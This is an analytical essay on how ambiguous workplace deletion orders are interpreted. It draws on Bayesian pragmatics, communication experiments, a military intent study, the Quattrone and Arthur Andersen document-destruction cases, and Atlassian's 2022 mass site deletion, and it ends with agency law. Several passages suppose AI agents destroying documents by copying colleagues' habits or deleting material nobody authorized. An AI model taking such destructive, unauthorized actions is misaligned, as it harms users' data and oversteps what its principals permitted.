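Suppose that "clean up old branches" has three possible readings: delete the merged branches on the laptop, delete the merged branches on the server too, or delete everything old, merged or not. The hearer starts with a prior for each reading, the probability that the speaker wants it before the hearer considers the exact words. The hearer also estimates how often a speaker who wanted each result would choose those words, say 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These chances fall because someone who wanted a more drastic deletion would more often have mentioned it, as Grice's maxim of quantity suggests. They need not add up to one, as they do here, because each describes a speaker with a different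 intention.

For each reading, the hearer multiplies the prior by the chance of the words given that reading, then divides by the sum of the three products. The result is the posterior, the probability of the reading given the words. People in team X rarely touch the server, while people in team Y routinely remove merged branches from it.

| Reading | Chance of these words | Team X: prior | Team X: product | Team X: posterior | Team Y: prior | Team Y: product | Team Y: posterior |
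|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local merged branches | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.34 |
| Remote merged branches too | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.64 |
| Everything old | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.350 | 0.99 (rounded) |

In both teams, the words favor the local reading over the server reading by two to one. In team X the prior favored the local reading by 2.8 to one, so the combined odds are 5.6 to one. In team Y the prior favored the server reading by 3.75 to one, and the words only reduce that to about 1.9 to one. Convention enters the calculation through the prior, which is why equally competent hearers take the same sentence to mean the laptop in one team and the server in the other.

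Some conventions attach to a particular expression, and these would instead change how likely a speaker is to use those words for a given meaning. The editor of Lieber's book mentions a lease in which "a thousand" rabbits meant 1,200. A landlord who wanted 1,200 rabbits would have been much more likely to write "a thousand" than an outsider would expect.

Team members learn their priors largely by working together, so a newcomer may bring the wrong ones. A programmer who moved from team X to team Y and kept her old priors would give the local reading a probability of 0.84 and feel no more doubt than she did before. An experienced member of team Y would give it 0.34.

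A few extra words can outweigh a strong prior. Suppose a speaker in team X says "clean up old branches, on the server too", and the probabilities that the speaker would use that wording under the three readings are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.3. The posterior probabilities of the readings are then about 0.09, 0.81 and 0.10.

These probabilities concern only what the speaker meant. In team Y, there is still about a one in three chance that the speaker did not want the server touched, even though the most likely reading is that they did. Whether that reading is safe enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be.

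One objection is that real hearers may not compute anything like this. Wilson and Sperber want an account of comprehension in "cognitively realistic terms", and few people could state a prior for what a colleague means by "old". In another paper, Sperber and Wilson argue that understanding speech takes more than a general ability to read minds, because it presents special challenges and has its own regularities. Bayes' rule, by contrast, treats a sentence like any other clue to what someone wants.

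Grice's work suggests a partial defense. He allowed that a hearer might grasp an implicature intuitively, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. Likewise, the calculation can show which conclusion the evidence supports, even if the hearer reached it by habit. We would need experiments to find out whether anything similar happens in people's heads, because the figures in the calculation are invented.

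The calculation also starts from a finished list of readings, but real hearers have to come up with the readings themselves. A new hire who doesn't know that the server keeps its own branches cannot assign any probability to deleting them. If Searle is right, no reading on the list is ever fully complete. "Delete the merged branches on my laptop", for example, doesn't settle what to do with a branch that the speaker merged an hour ago and has since started editing again.

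## How coworkers build and misjudge shared meanings

The Bayesian example assumed that each team already had its habits. Researchers have watched people form such habits in the laboratory and timed what happens when someone with different habits joins them.

### A private code for office pictures

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, gave pairs of students at two American universities the same 16 pictures of people in offices. In each round, the experimenter showed one student, the "manager", eight of the pictures in a set order. The manager described them in any words, and the other student, the "employee", had to pick out the same eight in the same order. Each student earned a dollar per round, minus a deduction for time, so a 250-second round paid each of them 17 cents and a 50-second round paid 83 cents. The pairs played 20 rounds and swapped roles every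 round.

Managers began with long descriptions. One pair first described a picture by mentioning its three people, where the woman was sitting, the charts on the computers, the men's ties and the woman's short blond hair. After several rounds, they just called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Two students named another picture "Uday Rao", because someone in it looked like a professor whose class they were both taking. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 95 in the tenth and 48 in the twentieth.

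The experimenters then merged two pairs. One manager described the pictures to two employees, a former partner and a newcomer from the other pair. In the first merged round, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. Newcomers took 146 seconds, but even the familiar employees took 114, partly because they had to wait while the manager explained names they already knew. By the fourth merged round, both took about 80 seconds. The average over the last five rounds was 61 seconds, still above the 52 that the pairs had averaged just before merging. Five control groups that had three members from the start were no slower than the pairs, so the extra listener doesn't explain the delay.

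Merged groups were still much faster than beginners. The newcomers knew the pictures well and only had to learn the manager's names for them, much as a new hire may have to learn which branches a team calls "old".

Before the merger, the students guessed the merged group's average time and could win money for a close guess. They had a record of every earlier round. Their average guess was 69 seconds, the true average was 86, and 33 of the 43 guesses were too optimistic. Afterwards, students tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale, the newcomers rated their old managers' competence at 6.7 on average and their new managers' at 4.8. The familiar employees also rated the newcomers below the manager they knew, though they acknowledged that the newcomers had the harder job.

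In a follow-up by Feiler and Camerer (2010), *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, students said how much extra pay they would want to join a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. Students in general judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who bid least were too optimistic. If the same holds in offices, the person who volunteers to tidy another team's server without a briefing may be the one who most underestimates how much there is to learn.

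Misunderstandings in these experiments mostly wasted time, because the employee could keep asking until the picture was clear. In one session, a newcomer had found the right picture but asked whether there was a cupboard in the back, to make sure. The manager and their original partner had always called the picture "coffee mugs", and the manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" The newcomer's caution was sensible, but it annoyed the manager. Someone who picks the wrong branches to delete may not find out until they have deleted them.

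### From one partner to a whole team

Each of the students' codes was shared by only two people, while a workplace convention is shared by a group. Brennan and Clark (1996) studied how much the names people use for objects depend on who they are talking to. In one of their studies, people in two separate conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. Within a conversation, partners soon settle on the same terms. Brennan and Clark explained this as a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement about how to think of the object. Speakers who had needed the word "loafer" to distinguish one shoe from several others often kept using it with the same partner when only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they returned to "shoe" more readily. Researchers still debate how closely such pacts are tied to particular partners.

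How a new partner learned the names also matters. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had speakers describe unusual figures to one partner and then to another. Speakers kept using the short names if the second partner had taken part silently in the first conversation. They used less efficient descriptions if the partner had only overheard it, even if that partner had also seen the figures. They treated a partner who had heard the conversation without seeing the figures much like a stranger.

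This experiment measured how speakers adjusted to their partners, not how much an overhearer could have understood. An agent that has read a team's old messages resembles an overhearer, so the team may have good reason to spell things out for it. It is less clear whether people do this. Gaubert, for one, gave his agent orders as short as those he might have given a colleague.

If every habit were tied to one partner, people would have to start again with each new colleague. Hawkins and colleagues, in *From partners to populations* (2021), propose a model in which people learn about individuals and about the community at the same time. In outline, it can be written as:

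P(Φ, θ₁, …, θₙ | D) ∝ P(Φ) × ∏ₖ P(θₖ | Φ) P(Dₖ | θₖ)

Here θₖ is how partner k uses words, Dₖ is what the learner has observed of that partner, D is all these observations, and Φ is how people in the community generally use words. The term P(θₖ | Φ) expresses how closely individuals follow the general usage. Each observation changes the learner's beliefs about the partner observed a lot and about everyone else a little.

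Suppose a new hire learns that when Ana says "clean up", she includes deleting merged branches on the server. The new hire will expect Ana to mean the same next time, but will have learned only a little about what Ben means. If Ben and Chen also mean what Ana does, she can reasonably expect the same of a fourth colleague she has never worked with. If Ben means only the branches on the laptop, she should remember each person's usage separately and remain unsure about the fourth. The model explains how pairs can have their own habits while a team also has a convention. It also allows for change, because learners keep adjusting as their partners do.

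The model is about what words mean to different speakers, and it applies to "clean up" only if the new hire finds out what her colleagues meant. In the picture game, both players soon knew whether they had understood each other. But a manager who asks for a cleanup may never look at what the employee deleted, and the employee may then take the manager's silence to mean that a wrong guess was right.

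### Rank, and orders that nobody questions

The students in these experiments shared a goal and mostly had equal standing. At work, one person can often give the other orders. In a 1976 study of directives in American English, Susan Ervin-Tripp distinguished six forms:

- statements of need, such as "I need those branches gone"
- imperatives, such as "Delete those branches"
- imperatives inside a question, such as "Could you delete those branches?"
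- requests for permission, such as "May I have the list of branches?"
- questions that leave the desired action unstated, such as "Are those branches still there?"
- hints, such as "The branch list is getting long"

How people phrased a directive depended on rank, on how well they knew each other, and on whether the task was part of the hearer's normal duties. Superiors could simply tell subordinates what they needed, while people tended to put an imperative inside a question when the hearer was of higher rank or the task was unusual. Hints worked best between people who shared a routine. Bernadette Vine analyzed recordings from New Zealand workplaces and found that, as well as rank, the purpose of the conversation and the point at which the directive came affected the phrasing.

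The form of a request therefore depends more on the relationship and the occasion than on the task. "Clean up old branches" and "Could you clean up old branches?" leave the same details unstated, and from a manager both are usually orders. Someone who hears a hint must also infer that the speaker wants something done.

Employees carry out many orders like "clean up" without asking why. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, they must understand it, believe that it fits the organization's purpose and their own interests, and be able to comply. Barnard thought that each employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders that they will follow without questioning the authority behind them. The zone is wider when the rewards of the job clearly outweigh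 its burdens.

Herbert Simon developed the idea in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), but preferred the term "acceptance" because a subordinate may obey an order they believe is mistaken. In a later paper, he compared employment with an ordinary sale. A sales contract specifies an action *x* in advance, while an employment contract specifies a wage and a set of actions *X*, from which the employer chooses *x* later, once it is clearer what the business needs. Workers can agree to this if they don't much mind which action the employer chooses, and employers gain because they don't have to decide everything when they hire someone.

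Both accounts describe which actions employees will perform on request, but "clean up old branches" can refer to more than one action. Deleting one's own merged branches probably falls inside a programmer's zone of acceptance, but deleting a colleague's unfinished work probably does not, and a programmer explicitly ordered to do it might well object. If the order just says "clean up", the programmer may take it for a routine chore and choose the broader reading without considering whether to object. Barnard recognized that much administrative work consists of interpreting orders for circumstances that the people giving them had not considered, and an employee who accepts an order without question still has to interpret it.

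The zones are theoretical concepts, and neither book measured how wide they are for destructive orders. They also depend on motives that an agent may not have, such as an employee's interest in wages and career prospects. An agent's compliance depends on its training and its harness.

### Speakers who think they were clear

Employees are less likely to get an explanation if the speaker sees no need for one. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested how well speakers judge whether they have been understood. They gave 40 pairs of people, mostly students, 16 ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". The speaker knew which meaning to convey and read the sentence aloud to the listener, who chose between two meanings. The speaker then turned away to avoid seeing the listener's face and estimated whether the listener had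 understood.

According to the *Chicago Maroon*, the university's student newspaper, speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners were right only 61% of the time, and guessing would have produced about 50%. The speakers knew every sentence was ambiguous but still relied too much on their tone of voice. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings and heard recordings, estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time. Keysar concluded that speaking causes the overestimate, perhaps because speakers know which pauses and stresses they meant to be helpful.

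Accounts of the study differ on what its 46% figure measures. The *Maroon* and the university's news office, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both report that speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong 46% of the time. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this and related experiments, gives 46% as the share of misunderstandings in which the speaker thought the listener had understood. The study's other figures support the essay. The news office reports that speakers wrongly thought they had failed in 12% of cases. If that means 12% of the cases in which listeners understood, speakers thought they had succeeded in 88% of the 61% that listeners understood and 46% of the 39% that they misunderstood. Those are 54% and 18% of all cases, which add up to the reported total of 72%. On that reading, a speaker who felt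 understood was wrong about a quarter of the time (18 out of 72), which is still too often when the request is to delete something.

The listeners were also as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. Many mistakes will therefore go uncaught if employees are only told to ask when they are unsure, because an employee who has misunderstood may feel no doubt.

People who know a convention can also overestimate how obvious it is to outsiders. The same essay describes an experiment by Keysar and Bly (1995) with an old idiom, "the goose hangs high". The researchers told some people it meant the future looks good and told others it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group expected an uninformed listener to arrive at the meaning they had just learned. A team may likewise forget that newcomers don't know what it means by "old".

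Keysar and Henly's speakers could rely on tone of voice, which writing removes. In five experiments on email, Kruger and colleagues (2005) found that writers overestimated how well they could communicate. For example, people who wrote sarcastic or serious remarks expected readers to recognize the tone more often than they did. Most orders to agents are typed too, but these results apply only in part, because a reader who correctly judges that a message is serious still doesn't know which branches it covers.

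Savitsky and colleagues (2011) describe a "closeness-communication bias", in which people overestimate how well they communicate, and do so more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. A friend may understand more than a stranger would, but less than the speaker assumes. One of Kruger's email experiments found no such difference between friends and strangers, so the effect may depend on the task. If the bias does extend to offices, people could be most careless when giving orders to the colleagues they know best.

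Keysar's research group describes a study of hospital interns who handed over their patients to the next shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not recognize as most important the information that the departing intern had considered most important. The interns nonetheless thought the handoffs were of high quality. They were trained, handoffs were a routine part of their job, and they had good reason to do them well.

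Another study by the group suggests why jargon can mislead people. Native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish, which resembles Italian, than when listening to a variety of Chinese. Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with the Chinese variety. A web developer and a storage administrator who both say "purge" may make a similar mistake, since the word is familiar to both and neither has a reason to ask what the other means by it.

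### Whether officers did what their commander wanted

Because military orders cannot cover everything, American commanders attach a statement of intent, which explains the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan fails. Shattuck (*Military Review*, 2000) tested how well this works in four active-duty battalions.

Each battalion commander wrote orders for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent, and four company commanders then planned their own parts. Shattuck's team wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could not carry out their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the companies had completed their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, and later judged what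 the company commanders decided.

The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%) as matching their intent. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and matched the intent only by coincidence. Another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted them because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the total is 11 of 32, or 34%. The result depends on who scores the decisions and whether coincidental matches count.

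The strict count may be too strict. Stewart (2022), in an article for the Canadian Army, asks whether written orders should lead subordinates to a single solution or set limits within which they look for the best one. If an order only sets limits, an officer can depart from what the commander pictured and still act properly. Similarly, someone who archives old branches when the speaker imagined deleting them may have done nothing wrong. Shattuck's lenient count partly allows for this because it relies on the commanders' own judgment.

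The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. With only 16 officers, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Students in the picture game, by contrast, built an efficient code in 20 rounds, naming the same pictures repeatedly and learning at once whether they had succeeded. Officers seldom had such practice. According to Shattuck, army schools taught them to write statements of intent but gave them almost no opportunity to interpret one. He proposed recording commanders and their subordinates on video as they reasoned aloud about the same invented reports, then having them compare the recordings.

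Some of the failures occurred because commanders and subordinates disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay", although the army defines these terms and trains its officers to use them. Other officers misjudged the enemy's position or stuck to their assigned task after events had made it pointless. Officers who matched their commander's intent had specifically referred to the written statement of it, while those who didn't match it generally hadn't. This doesn't prove that referring to the statement helped, since more careful officers may have done both.

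Longer orders were not necessarily clearer. Shattuck quotes a brigade commander's written intent that detailed each unit's task, and so left subordinates little freedom if a task became impossible. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander named one priority and explained that another force could not get through if they failed. Shattuck considered this the better statement. In a cleanup request, a reason such as "the list is too long to read" may similarly help more than several lines of instructions.

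### What nobody has asked employees

No published study appears to have asked employees what "clean up", "reset" or "purge" covers in their own workplace. It is therefore unknown how often coworkers agree on what "clean up old branches" means, and there is no human score to compare with an agent's.

Coworkers probably overestimate how well others understand their orders to delete things, as speakers did in several other settings, but the size of the error may differ. Keysar and Henly chose ambiguous sentences and gave listeners no surrounding conversation, so coworkers who know the project should do better than 61%. However, the study's listeners had only two meanings to choose from, and a destructive order can have many more.

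The naming experiments are most useful for understanding targets, such as how a pair could come to agree on which branches are "the old ones". Nobody in the picture game had to decide what to do with a picture or whether the result should be permanent. Shattuck's officers did have to choose an action and how far to take it, but they were responding to surprises in a simulated battle. An office worker who does the same cleanup every Friday should find it easier to match what the manager wants.

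These experiments also gave people little reason to favor a cautious reading. A student who picked the wrong picture lost a few cents and could pick again. If a wrong guess could permanently delete files, the same student might ask first or show the manager a list, as Gaubert expected a developer to do. Or the student might delete the files, as certain as Keysar and Henly's mistaken listeners. We can't tell from these studies how often employees would do each.

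Researchers would also have to measure agreement team by team. Suppose that nine people in a team of ten take "clean up old branches" to mean deleting them from the laptop only, and eight in another team of ten take it to include the server. Each team has a fairly strong default, but a survey that combined them would count 11 people for the laptop only and 9 for the server too, which could make it look as if the phrase has no settled meaning. An agent that learned the combined figures would serve neither team well.

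## Three workplaces where people were told to delete

Some workplace orders to delete left unusually detailed records because they ended in a trial or an outage. Prosecutors accused managers at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of using a routine reminder to get evidence destroyed. At the software company Atlassian, one team deleted hundreds of customer sites by mistake when another team only wanted to retire an app. The records show what people wrote, what they knew at the time and what their colleagues then did. We can't estimate from them how often such orders go wrong, because orders that go well are rarely investigated.

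### "Time to clean up those files"

In 2000, Frank Quattrone ran a technology group of about 400 bankers at Credit Suisse First Boston. US authorities were investigating how the bank allocated shares in initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell stock to the public. *United States of America, Appellee, v. Frank Quattrone, Defendant-appellant* (Wesley, 2006), the appeals court's opinion, reconstructs the events from emails and testimony.

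On Sunday, December 3, David Brodsky, one of the bank's senior lawyers, told Quattrone that a federal grand jury had demanded testimony and documents about IPO allocation. Brodsky asked him not to discuss it with anyone. The next day Richard Char, a banker in the group, sent Quattrone and a few others a draft email. Char expected investors to sue over IPOs that had lost value, and suggested that the bankers catch up on "file cleanup" before the holidays. His draft ended, "Today, it's administrative housekeeping. In January, it could be improper destruction of evidence." Quattrone replied that he "shouldn't make jokes like that on email!"

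Another employee, who didn't know about the grand jury, told Char to go ahead. Char dropped the joke and sent the email to all the group's bankers under the heading "Time to clean up those files". He quoted the bank's document retention policy, which listed five kinds of document to keep after a deal, such as regulatory filings and signed agreements. Everything else should be discarded, including notes, drafts, valuation analyses and internal memos. He also reminded them that a lawsuit would suspend the policy, and that the bank's rules would then forbid them to clean up files.

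Quattrone began a reply that day but left it unfinished. On December 5, Brodsky phoned and advised him to hire a lawyer, because he would probably have to testify. Brodsky also told him that someone had leaked the investigations to the *Wall Street Journal*. That evening Quattrone finished his reply and sent it to the group with Char's email underneath. He mentioned that he had once been a key witness in a securities case and wrote, "i strongly advise you to follow these procedures." At least some bankers began or continued cleaning out their files. On December 6, the legal department told them to stop, citing "a routine regulatory inquiry".

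This order left little to interpretation compared with "clean up old branches". The bankers knew which documents to keep and what to do with the rest. Under cross-examination, Char agreed that the main point of his email was to discard whatever the policy didn't require them to keep. The remaining dispute was over whether the policy still applied that week and what Quattrone was trying to achieve by endorsing it.

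Prosecutors argued that he had directed hundreds of subordinates to destroy documents that he knew the authorities wanted. They relied heavily on timing, because he had put the reply aside on Monday and completed it on Tuesday, hours after Brodsky phoned with the bad news. They also pointed to a conversation in January 2003, when he told the bank's top lawyer, Gary Lynch, that he hadn't known about the investigations when he sent the email, although he had.

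Quattrone testified that he was only supporting a colleague's reminder to follow company policy. He said he had never read the subpoena and thought the investigations concerned hedge funds that paid inflated commissions to obtain shares, not his bankers' deal files. His lawyers showed that he had sent many emails that evening while trying to get home for dinner with his family. He blamed the false statement to Lynch on a faulty memory. A lawyer at the bank had given him a packet of old emails to refresh it, but the packet did not include the exchange about the grand jury.

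The bank's lawyers gave Quattrone some support. Brodsky, who had phoned him on December 7 to call the email a serious problem, testified that he did not think Quattrone had done anything wrong in sending it. Another lawyer testified that bankers had no duty to preserve documents unless they had been notified to do so or knew that a lawsuit or subpoena called for them. According to a press report relayed by Investment Executive, Lynch at first dismissed the email, saying "This is done every day on Wall Street".

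The first jury could not agree on a verdict. A second convicted Quattrone on three counts of obstruction and witness tampering, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. In March 2006, the appeals court threw out the convictions and ordered a new trial under a different judge. It held that a rational jury could have found him guilty on the evidence. But the trial judge had in effect told jurors that they could treat the email as sufficiently connected to the investigation if Quattrone had called for destroying documents covered by a subpoena, even if he didn't know they were covered. Wesley wrote that this left "a bare-bones strict liability crime". A new jury would have to find that Quattrone knew roughly what the investigators had asked for and intended his bankers to destroy it.

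### Following the policy at Arthur Andersen

Less than a year after Quattrone's email, Arthur Andersen's staff destroyed documents on a much larger scale. Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which was about to collapse. The fullest account of the shredding is the prosecution's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, in which Clement, Wray and Collery asked the Supreme Court in 2004 to leave the firm's conviction in place. They chose their evidence to suit that purpose.

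Andersen's document policy required auditors to keep what supported their final opinion and destroy the rest, including drafts and handwritten notes. Staff widely ignored the policy, and on October 10, 2001, a partner named Michael Odom urged colleagues to comply. He said that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and somebody sued the next day, "that's great", because whatever might have interested anyone would be "gone and irretrievable".

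Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, had written in her notes on October 9 that an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was "highly probable". On October 12, she recorded the Enron matter in the firm's computer system as a government regulatory investigation. Minutes later, she emailed Odom to suggest reminding the Enron team of the policy. Andersen received a copy of the SEC's letter to Enron on October 19, and the next day Temple twice told colleagues on a conference call to make sure they followed the policy. On October 23, David Duncan, who led the Enron team, called an urgent, mandatory meeting and gave the whole team the same instruction.

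The team of more than a hundred accountants then destroyed nearly two tons of paper and tens of thousands of emails and other files. On October 26, a partner who heard the shredders running warned Duncan that "this wouldn't be the best time in the world" to shred documents, but the shredding continued. The SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on November 8, and the shredding ended the next day, when Duncan's assistant sent an email headed "Stop the Shredding".

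The policy did not permit this. It prohibited destroying related information "in cases of threatened litigation", and it gave SEC investigations as an example of when staff could not alter or delete material. Someone who followed the policy exactly would have kept every Enron document from October 20 at the latest, but the team took the reminder to mean that they should destroy documents.

Grice's account of conversation suggests how that could happen. People rarely get an urgent reminder of a rule that everyone has long ignored, so a listener looks for a reason, and the obvious one that October was the SEC's interest in Enron. Implied instructions usually do no harm at work and save a lot of explanation, but speakers can take back what they only implied. A manager can therefore give an order this way and later deny it by truthfully saying, "I only told them to follow the policy." This doesn't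 prove that Temple or Duncan intended the shredding, because someone who sincerely wanted staff to follow the policy, including its ban on destroying evidence, could have used the same words.

Prosecutors charged Andersen with witness tampering, alleging that the firm had "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded its employees to withhold or destroy documents. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the trial judge told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". The jury convicted the firm in 2002, and the judge fined it $500,000. Andersen's clients had already left, and the firm had collapsed before the trial. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005.

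The law scholar John Hasnas sets out the Court's reasoning in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. Persuading someone to withhold information from the government is not always wrong. A mother may persuade her son to use his right to remain silent, and a manager may tell employees to comply with a valid retention policy, even one designed partly to keep information from the government. To separate corrupt persuasion from the harmless kind, the Court decided that only people "conscious of wrongdoing" could knowingly and corruptly persuade others. The jury should have had to find both that the persuader was conscious of wrongdoing and that the persuader had a particular official proceeding in mind. That proceeding need not have begun, but the persuader must at least have foreseen it.

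The Court ruled on what prosecutors had to prove, not on whether Andersen had behaved properly, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out. It's also unclear whether the jury convicted because of the shredding. Hasnas, citing one of the firm's own court filings, writes that the verdict appears to have rested solely on Temple's advice to Duncan to alter a memo about an Enron press release. So no court made a final ruling on what "follow the policy" meant in Houston that October.

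In 2002, Congress made it a crime to knowingly destroy documents in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started. The maximum sentence is 20 years. An employee who obeys an order to destroy documents for this purpose may therefore be committing a crime, and so may the manager who gives the order.

### The wrong identifiers at Atlassian

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which businesses use to track work and share documents, and it hosts each customer's products together on what it calls a site. It had bought an app called Insight and built the app's functions into one of its own products, so it no longer needed the separate version that some customers still had. Nobody disputes that the company wanted to remove that version. Atlassian (2022) describes at length what happened when its engineers tried.

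One team at Atlassian asked another to delete the old app, and the second team used an existing script that took a list of identifiers. The first team supplied the identifiers of the sites where the app was installed instead of the identifier of each copy of the app. Atlassian calls this a "communication gap" and doesn't quote the messages, but the mistake is easy to imagine, because a list of sites is the right answer to the question "Where do we need to delete the app?"

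In English, no engineer would confuse "delete the app from these sites" with "delete these sites". But the deletion software accepted identifiers for either apps or sites and deleted whatever each one referred to, without warning the engineers which kind they had entered.

Several checks failed to catch the error:

1. Colleagues reviewed the script before it ran, but they looked at which software function it called and how. They did not check what the identifiers referred to.
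2. Engineers tested the script in a practice environment. The customers' identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not have revealed that they were the wrong ones.
3. The engineers then ran the script on 30 real sites, where it deleted the app and nothing else. Somebody had compiled that list before the misunderstanding, and it contained the correct app identifiers.
4. On April 5, 2022, they ran the script on the remaining list. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

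The trial on 30 sites was a sensible precaution, but it tested the script without using the list that contained the fault. Its success probably made the engineers more confident.

The first customer complained at 07:46, when the script still had 15 minutes to run. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script had deleted the sites through a standard procedure. Staff confirmed at 08:53 that the script was the cause. The script had also deleted contact details for the customers' administrators. Most of the affected customers could not use the normal form to ask for help, because it required a valid site address and theirs no longer existed.

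Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore a single site, but it had never prepared to restore hundreds at once while other customers were using the same databases. Its first method created a new site with new identifiers for each deleted one, so engineers had to replace the old identifiers wherever other systems had stored them. This would have taken three weeks, so on April 9 engineers proposed a second method that reused the old identifiers.

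| | New identifiers | Old identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70 | More than 30 |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

Hundreds of engineers and support staff took about two weeks to reverse 23 minutes of deletion. The first customers regained access on April 8 and the last on April 18, so some were without their products for up to 14 days. According to Atlassian, no customer lost more than five minutes of data, although some databases for 57 customers were first restored to an older state and needed further repair.

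The teams may have differed about more than the target. In an earlier account quoted by TechRadar (2022), Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, wrote that the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. He said the engineers had run it with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". The later review doesn't mention the wrong mode. Viswanath also wrote that the old app needed to be "deactivated", according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, while the review uses "delete". He may have used the words interchangeably. But if the first team did ask for a deactivation, the second team got both the target and the permanence wrong, and correcting either mistake would have made the damage much smaller.

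After the outage, Atlassian blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised that when staff deleted customer data in future, the data would at first be recoverable. In a November 2022 update, the company reported that it had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing a built-in delay for deleting sites.

Knowing each other's habits better would probably not have helped these teams much. If anyone had asked whether retiring an app should include deleting 883 customer sites, both teams would have immediately said no. They shared the right default, but nobody checked the list against it. An explicit order can still be wrong, and here the identifiers, the most precise part of the order, caused the damage.

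### Why copying colleagues isn't enough

Shared habits were part of the problem at Andersen. If a researcher had asked the Houston team in late October 2001 what "follow the document policy" meant, most would presumably have said it meant shredding everything outside the official audit file. They might have agreed more closely than most programming teams would on the meaning of "old branches". Such agreement shows that a group has a convention, but the convention can still be harmful.

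An agent that learned its defaults by watching that team would have learned to shred, and could have done it faster than the accountants. Had it watched the same people a few months earlier, when they were ignoring the policy and keeping their drafts, it would have learned to keep drafts. According to the prosecution's brief, the team deleted at least three times as many electronic documents as usual. An agent that knew the normal rate would have had some reason to question the order, but one that had seen only the weeks of shredding would have taken it for everyday practice.

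The bankers at Credit Suisse First Boston would have been harder to warn. If Lynch was right that people on Wall Street sent such emails every day, Quattrone's message looked the same to them whether he wanted files tidied or evidence destroyed. Most of them presumably did not know about the grand jury, since Brodsky was keeping it secret, and the exception Char described covered lawsuits but did not mention investigations. A conscientious banker could have read the whole email, followed it exactly and destroyed something the grand jury wanted. No rule for interpreting the words would have prevented that. Someone who knew about the investigation had to tell the bankers to stop, and the legal department did so a day after Quattrone's email.

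Andersen's auditors had more information to help them interpret such an instruction. Enron's troubles were in the news, and on October 23 its chief executive declined to answer analysts' questions because of possible lawsuits and the SEC's inquiry. When Andersen's office in Portland, Oregon, received an urgent message from Houston to "clean up the files", a senior supervisor declined on behalf of the team there. The supervisor later explained that people who expect to have to produce documents shouldn't destroy anything.

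The supervisor's rule was narrow enough to let staff clear out old drafts in ordinary times, which the Supreme Court accepted that companies may tell them to do. An agent that suspected a cover-up behind every request to tidy a folder would be of little use. But the supervisor's judgment would be hard to learn from records of what employees deleted. Those records would include the two tons of paper destroyed in Houston but not the refusal in Portland, because nothing was deleted there.

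## What an order authorizes

The supervisor in Andersen's Portland office seems to have understood what Houston wanted when it told the team to "clean up the files", but declined to do it. Agents more often understand the goal and then do something nobody authorized. An employee who deletes a colleague's unfinished draft because the shared disk is full may have understood the manager's goal, and the deletion does serve it, but nobody permitted it. Courts have long settled such disputes between people, and their rules are one way to decide what a short order permits.

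### What a representative may do

Lawyers call the person who gives instructions the principal and the person who acts on them the agent, though "representative" is a clearer word for the second person when AI agents are also being discussed. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the case law. According to the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a representative has actual authority for an action when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take it.

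Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, extends this authority to actions that the principal's communication "designated or implied" and to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the representative reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the representative knows that the principal gives a word a special meaning, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the same position would take it to mean, given the circumstances the representative has notice of.

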